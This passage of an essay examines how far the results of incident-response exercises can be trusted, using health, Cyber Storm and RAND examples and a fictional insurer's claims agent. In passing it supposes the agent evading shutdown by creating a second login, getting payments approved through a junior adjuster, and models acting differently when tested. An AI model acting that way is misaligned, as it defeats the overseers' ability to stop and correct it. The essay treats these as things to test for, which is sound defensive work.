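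An exercise can also show testers what to check, because it reveals which of an AI's behaviors the staff rely on. If Calder's team asked the agent to explain the split claims and believed the answer, engineers can recreate the fault on a copy of the agent, ask the same question a thousand times and count how many answers are true. If the team planned to take away the agent's power to approve payments, engineers can test whether it tries to get payments through another way, such as by asking a junior adjuster to approve them.

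Testers can also use the times recorded in an exercise. Suppose Calder's staff take 40 minutes from the first report to stop the agent completely. The engineers can give the agent 40 minutes in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with its real permissions and a strong reason to avoid being stopped, and see how far it gets. If it creates a second login in 25 minutes, Calder has to respond faster or reduce what the agent can reach.

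## How far the results of an exercise can be trusted

In an exercise, the staff of Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, might take 40 minutes to stop their claims agent. That figure comes from one afternoon, with people who knew they were in an exercise, which limits how far engineers can rely on it for planning. The exercise may have taught the staff something, exposed a real weakness, or predicted what they will do when the agent really goes wrong. These claims need different evidence, and the last is by far the hardest to support.

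### What participants learn

Most of the research concerns health emergencies, partly because hospitals have to rehearse them. England's health service requires a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program* (2026), a US government reading list, summarizes a 2017 review of such exercises. The review found that they improved participants' knowledge, confidence and understanding of their roles, but it was unclear whether this led to a better response in a real emergency.

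Research on how exercises affect real emergencies is still underdeveloped, according to *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviewed 15 studies for lessons on designing exercises. Ten of these described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. The lessons often came from the people who had designed the exercises.

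Many studies also measure participants' opinions. After a pandemic exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 percent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared. Knowledge tests are stronger evidence. In one US training course covered by *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, average scores rose from 72 to 94. But people who know the chain of command on a test may still find it harder to use in a real emergency, when it is night and many phone lines are busy.

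### Two warnings before the Manchester bombing

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, health staff in the region had held two mass-casualty exercises. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise, and Exercise Socrates ran in real time with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport.

In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their training higher on average than the other 50 did (3.61 against 3.06), a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the two groups rated their performance during the response about the same (4.06 and 3.94) and were about equally clear about their roles.

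Skryabina and colleagues asked people to grade themselves, so they overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. But the similar ratings from staff who attended the exercises and staff who missed them don't show that the exercises failed. Some who missed them said they were glad to work beside colleagues who had attended, and working together would narrow the gap between the groups.

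The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. One responder kept space in the operating theaters for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. Another described a problem with blood transfusions that the exercise had exposed and staff had solved before the attack. The region also used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals while it was still in development, because Socrates had given people confidence in it.

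Live practice seems to have helped more than discussion. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. However, Elsa was mainly for commanders, so the gap may partly reflect the attendees' different jobs. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a relatively cheap simulation method. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods bring many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, so Calder could probably teach its staff a good deal on a copy of the claims system.

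In May 2016, Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping center. The force duty officer, the inspector in charge of the early response, had more to do than one person could manage. The same problem arose in the Manchester Arena bombing a year later. Within 26 minutes of the blast, the duty officer was struggling to fill all his roles, and colleagues had difficulty reaching him by phone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. He told the public inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chairman disagreed. In a 2022 statement from Greater Manchester Police, the chief constable admitted that the force had not acted on what earlier exercises had taught it about the burden on the duty officer.

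One exercise was enough to reveal this weakness. If an exercise shows that Calder's emergency number for its supplier is dead, that finding holds even if the rest was unrealistic. Winchester Accord also predicted what would happen in a real attack, but only because nobody fixed the problem. Once an organization fixes a problem, as the hospitals did with some of theirs, nobody can know whether it would have recurred.

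Manchester is also close to the best case for a rehearsal. The health exercises rehearsed a similar kind of attack in the same city about eight weeks before the real one. One responder couldn't say whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. We also hear about Winchester Accord because a problem it revealed later occurred in a real attack, and we would not hear a similar story about a failure that every exercise missed. Participants in the exercises described in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* rated them lowest for identifying key gaps.

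### The arithmetic of few runs

A claim about how often something happens needs many runs. If a problem occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it occurs in every one of n independent runs is pⁿ. When it does occur in every run, the lowest p that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is 0.05^(1/n), the value at which pⁿ = 0.05.

In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, players argued about who was behind the attack. At 95 percent confidence, this shows only that at least 47 percent of such groups would have that argument (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). Likewise, after twenty successful shutdowns in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, or about one in seven (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14).

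| Independent runs | If a problem appears in every run, its true share is at least | If a problem never appears, its true share is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

We can learn even less from mixed results. Players disagreed about enlisting the public in two of RAND's four runs, so the true share of groups that would disagree could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

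These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the runs are independent and that the players represent the people who would face the crisis. RAND made small changes between runs based on experience from the earlier ones, which is sensible but lets the first group influence what the fourth group discusses. If the four runs therefore gave only as much information as two independent ones, the 47 percent would fall to 22 percent.

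The players weren't a random sample of officials either. RAND looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or were recommended by invitees or its own experts. A real cabinet would probably include several people who had never thought about AI. The percentages also describe only exercises of this kind, and running more of them wouldn't show how often the same things would happen in real crises.

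An organization also can't assume that another's result applies to it. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports on two simulated attacks by CISA whose outcomes differed greatly.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for wargames. Some want to run them like experiments. RAND uses its games mainly to explore a problem that nobody understands well yet, and plans to look for the best policies only after many more runs of each scenario. RAND's approach is right for exploration. Players in a single run pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised telecommunications, and that point is as useful as it would be if all four groups had made it. But it is a mistake to treat a finding that "all four groups" did something as a measure of how officials behave.

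An organization that can run only a few drills can learn more from each by measuring a quantity, such as the time taken, instead of recording only a pass or fail. Suppose Calder's staff stop the agent in 12, 13, 15, 18 and 22 minutes, against a limit of 30. Five passes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. But if drill times follow a bell curve, the next drill will probably take between 4 and 28 minutes, which is a wide range but one Calder can plan with.

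### What distorts a result

Repeating an exercise doesn't make its results more accurate if every run is wrong in the same direction. The table lists the most common distortions, with a remedy for each and the remedy's drawbacks.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know the date | They reread the plan the night before | An unannounced drill, with one controller who can end it | Staff may later mistake a real alarm for a drill |
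| Little is at stake | People agree to steps they would resist in real life | Make a small part real, such as an hour without the agent | Some customers wait longer |
| Junior staff defer to the boss | One person's opinion looks like a consensus | Private written answers before anyone speaks | The discussion starts more slowly |
| The script contains its conclusion | Players "discover" the gap that the writer left | Written predictions, and a second group that plays without the gap | Twice as many players |
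| The sponsor wants a certain answer | The report stresses findings that suit the sponsor | An outside observer who can read the raw notes | Outsiders have interests too |
| People come away overconfident | Feeling ready passes for being ready | Repeat the task months later and score it | Staff may learn the test |

Deference is easy to underestimate because a meeting where everyone agrees looks like a success. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites earlier research that lists organizational hierarchy and unequal power as barriers to practical exercises. At Calder, an outside observer could compare the adjusters' written answers with what they say after the head of claims has spoken.

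Scripts can also make the normal response harmful. In a 2016 national exercise described in the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm V After Action Report* (2016), the simulated malware permanently disabled a computer if staff blocked the attackers' addresses. Blocking is the normal response, so many players did it and made things worse. The report concludes that responders should weigh risks before acting. They probably should, but blocking did harm here because the writers had chosen malware that made it harmful. To learn how often habit does harm, the organizers would have needed a second group facing malware that blocking would stop.

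The easiest remedy is for each organizer to write down, before the session, what they expect the players to find, and to seal the list. If the report contains only what was on the lists, the organizers have learned nothing new from the exercise, though the players may have learned a great deal. RAND's list would surely have included the request for faster attribution, but perhaps not the objection about telecommunications.

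The predictions also help readers judge whether the sponsor's interests affected the results, because they show what the organizers hoped to hear. RAND's funders for the Robot Insurgency exercises included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they did here. But RAND's own analysts watched the sessions and decided which issues had been critical, and only an outsider with the notes could check that choice.

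To find out whether an exercise teaches anything, Calder would need a control group. It could pick 20 of its 40 adjusters at random for a session on spotting wrong fraud scores, then test all 40 two months later on old claims with some scores swapped. If 14 of the trained adjusters and 6 of the others noticed the swaps, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 times. If 12 and 8 noticed, chance would produce such a gap about a third of the time, and Calder couldn't conclude much. The adjusters should take the test separately, or the trained ones will help their neighbors, as they seem to have done in Manchester.

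### The same lessons for eighteen years

Overconfidence is hard to detect from within a single exercise. After the 2016 exercise in Cyber Storm, a series that the US government began in 2006, 96 percent of questionnaire respondents said that taking part would help them prepare for a cyber incident. This was the fifth exercise in the series, so it is possible to check whether the lessons of earlier ones had lasted.

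The first exercise produced eight lessons, and the department listed 66 activities to address them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 were still under way, with no completion dates, and 7 had not begun. That left 43 finished after two and a half years, by which time the second exercise had already taken place and revealed many similar problems. The count of 43 also overstates the progress made, because some of the activities consisted of holding meetings.

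The later reports can be compared with this one, including DHS's *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) and *Informing Cyber Storm V* (2015), which reviews the fourth round; and CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) and *Cyber Storm IX* (2024).

| Exercise | Finding about who does what | Finding about sharing information |
|---|---|---|
| I, 2006 | Roles and responsibilities need improvement | Access to information needs improvement |
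| II, 2008 | Better than in 2006, but roles still need clarifying | Some important relationships work in only one direction |
| IV, 2011–2014 | Plans must define roles clearly | Players are willing to share but unsure what, when and with whom |
| V, 2016 | Confusion about who belongs to the national coordinating groups and what activates them | Problems remain with thresholds, channels, speed and legal liability |
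| VII, 2020 | Agencies could improve how they score incidents | Recognizing a coordinated attack depends on broad sharing |
| IX, 2024 | Participants don't understand federal coordination well | Companies might report sooner if the government shared more, and faster |

Similar findings from one exercise to the next do not necessarily mean that nobody learned anything. The department's 2009 report calls the pattern "desirable and to be expected" because the series keeps growing and one problem can have many causes. This defense has some merit. More than 1,200 people took part in 2016 and more than 2,200 in 2024, when the exercise centered on food and agriculture, a sector that earlier rounds had neglected. Newcomers will repeat mistakes that earlier participants made. Some things also improved. For example, communication with the public was better in the second exercise than in the first.

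But newcomers can't explain everything. In 2010, players tested an interim national plan for cyber incidents and found it sound, though its roles and procedures were unfinished. In 2016, the players in Cyber Storm V had no current, signed national plan to test. Writing one was the government's job, so a change of participants can't explain the gap. The government published a plan later that year, but by 2024 participants still had a poor grasp of how it was supposed to work.

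The findings are worded so vaguely that progress is hard to judge. "Improve information sharing" can appear in every report, because sharing can always be better. A finding such as "the first company's warning took six hours to reach the others" would let the next exercise show whether anything had changed. Organizers of AI exercises will almost certainly hear that people should share more information, and they should press for a measurement, a person responsible and a date for repeating the same task. In 2008 the auditors advised completing the fixes before holding the next exercise, and the case of Manchester's police shows what can happen when a known problem is left unfixed.

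### Replacing people with AI players

Language models could play the cabinet in a thousand runs overnight, but this would solve the problem of few runs only if the models behave like the people they replace.

So far, the evidence is discouraging. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited in newer work such as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), compared expert humans with language models in simulated wargames and found that they behaved differently. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which models played countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All the models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases nuclear.

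Those were older models, and newer ones are much more capable. *AI Arms and Influence* reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises. But a model can reason well and still not act like a tired minister who distrusts his general. An exercise meant to show what officials would do has to reproduce their mistakes too.

A simulation that uses language models in place of human players also has to reproduce the disagreements among those players. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked people and models to judge the likely payoffs of games, a much simpler task than managing a crisis. Models that reason step by step generally came closer to human judgments than other models, but in some games no model reproduced the spread of human opinion. The models without step-by-step reasoning resembled one another more than they resembled people. A simulated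 cabinet built from them might agree far too easily, and it might lack a player who raises questions the others miss, such as whether the phones still work.

Models tend to behave differently in tests, and this may also affect how they play in an exercise, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. Human players also know they are in an exercise, but organizers have decades of experience with how that affects people.

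If 900 of 1,000 simulated cabinets isolate a data center, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But the result describes one model with one set of instructions. The figure for real cabinets could differ by 50 points, and more runs would not reveal the error. Researchers could check for such errors by giving models a scenario that people have already played and comparing the results. They can also measure a model's leanings before assigning it a role, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does for escalation and arms control.

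AI players are more useful for testing a draft. If simulated teams with very different instructions all reach the same ending, the script is probably forcing it, and the writer can fix this before 15 officials spend an afternoon on the exercise. Models can also play an opponent or assist the umpire. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) is relevant to the umpire's role because it applies the practices of wargame umpires to AI systems that grade other work. But a simulated head of claims can't discover that Calder's real one has an outdated phone list, and Calder's staff don't learn anything when AI players take their place.

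### The price of secrecy

Participants in Cyber Storm II signed nondisclosure agreements to keep details of their systems and vulnerabilities from leaking. When some of them discussed the lessons at a security conference a few weeks later, they could offer few specifics, according to Route Fifty's *Lessons from Cyber Storm II* (2008). The organizers had also promised not to assign fault or say who had done what.

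There are good reasons for such rules. An engineer is less likely to admit that nobody has tested the off switch if a regulator or customer will read about it. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would also be very useful to an attacker.

But secrecy makes the published record look better than the full record. Suppose 20 companies each rehearse shutting down an AI agent, and ten fail. If only the successful ones publish, outsiders see ten successes in ten attempts. Using the earlier formula, they would estimate a success rate of at least 74 percent, when the real rate was 50 percent. The other companies also lose the chance to learn from the ten failures, which were probably more instructive than the successes. Outsiders can compare Winchester Accord with the real attack because a public inquiry heard evidence about both, but most exercises never get such an inquiry.

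Companies can publish some details of their exercises and withhold others. Calder, for example, could report how many drills it held, what counted as success, how long each shutdown took and the general cause of any failure, while keeping its logins and system diagrams private. The Cyber Storm reports already describe problems without naming the organizations that had them. In an October 2026 FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu calls for exercise criteria that agencies and infrastructure operators would share. With common criteria, an outsider could compare two companies' results without seeing either one's private details.

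A company could still leave out its bad results. To prevent this, it could register each exercise and the organizers' predictions with an outside body beforehand, and report the outcome within an agreed time. A missing report would then be noticeable. The registration would have to stay sealed until after the exercise, because a public date would warn the staff.
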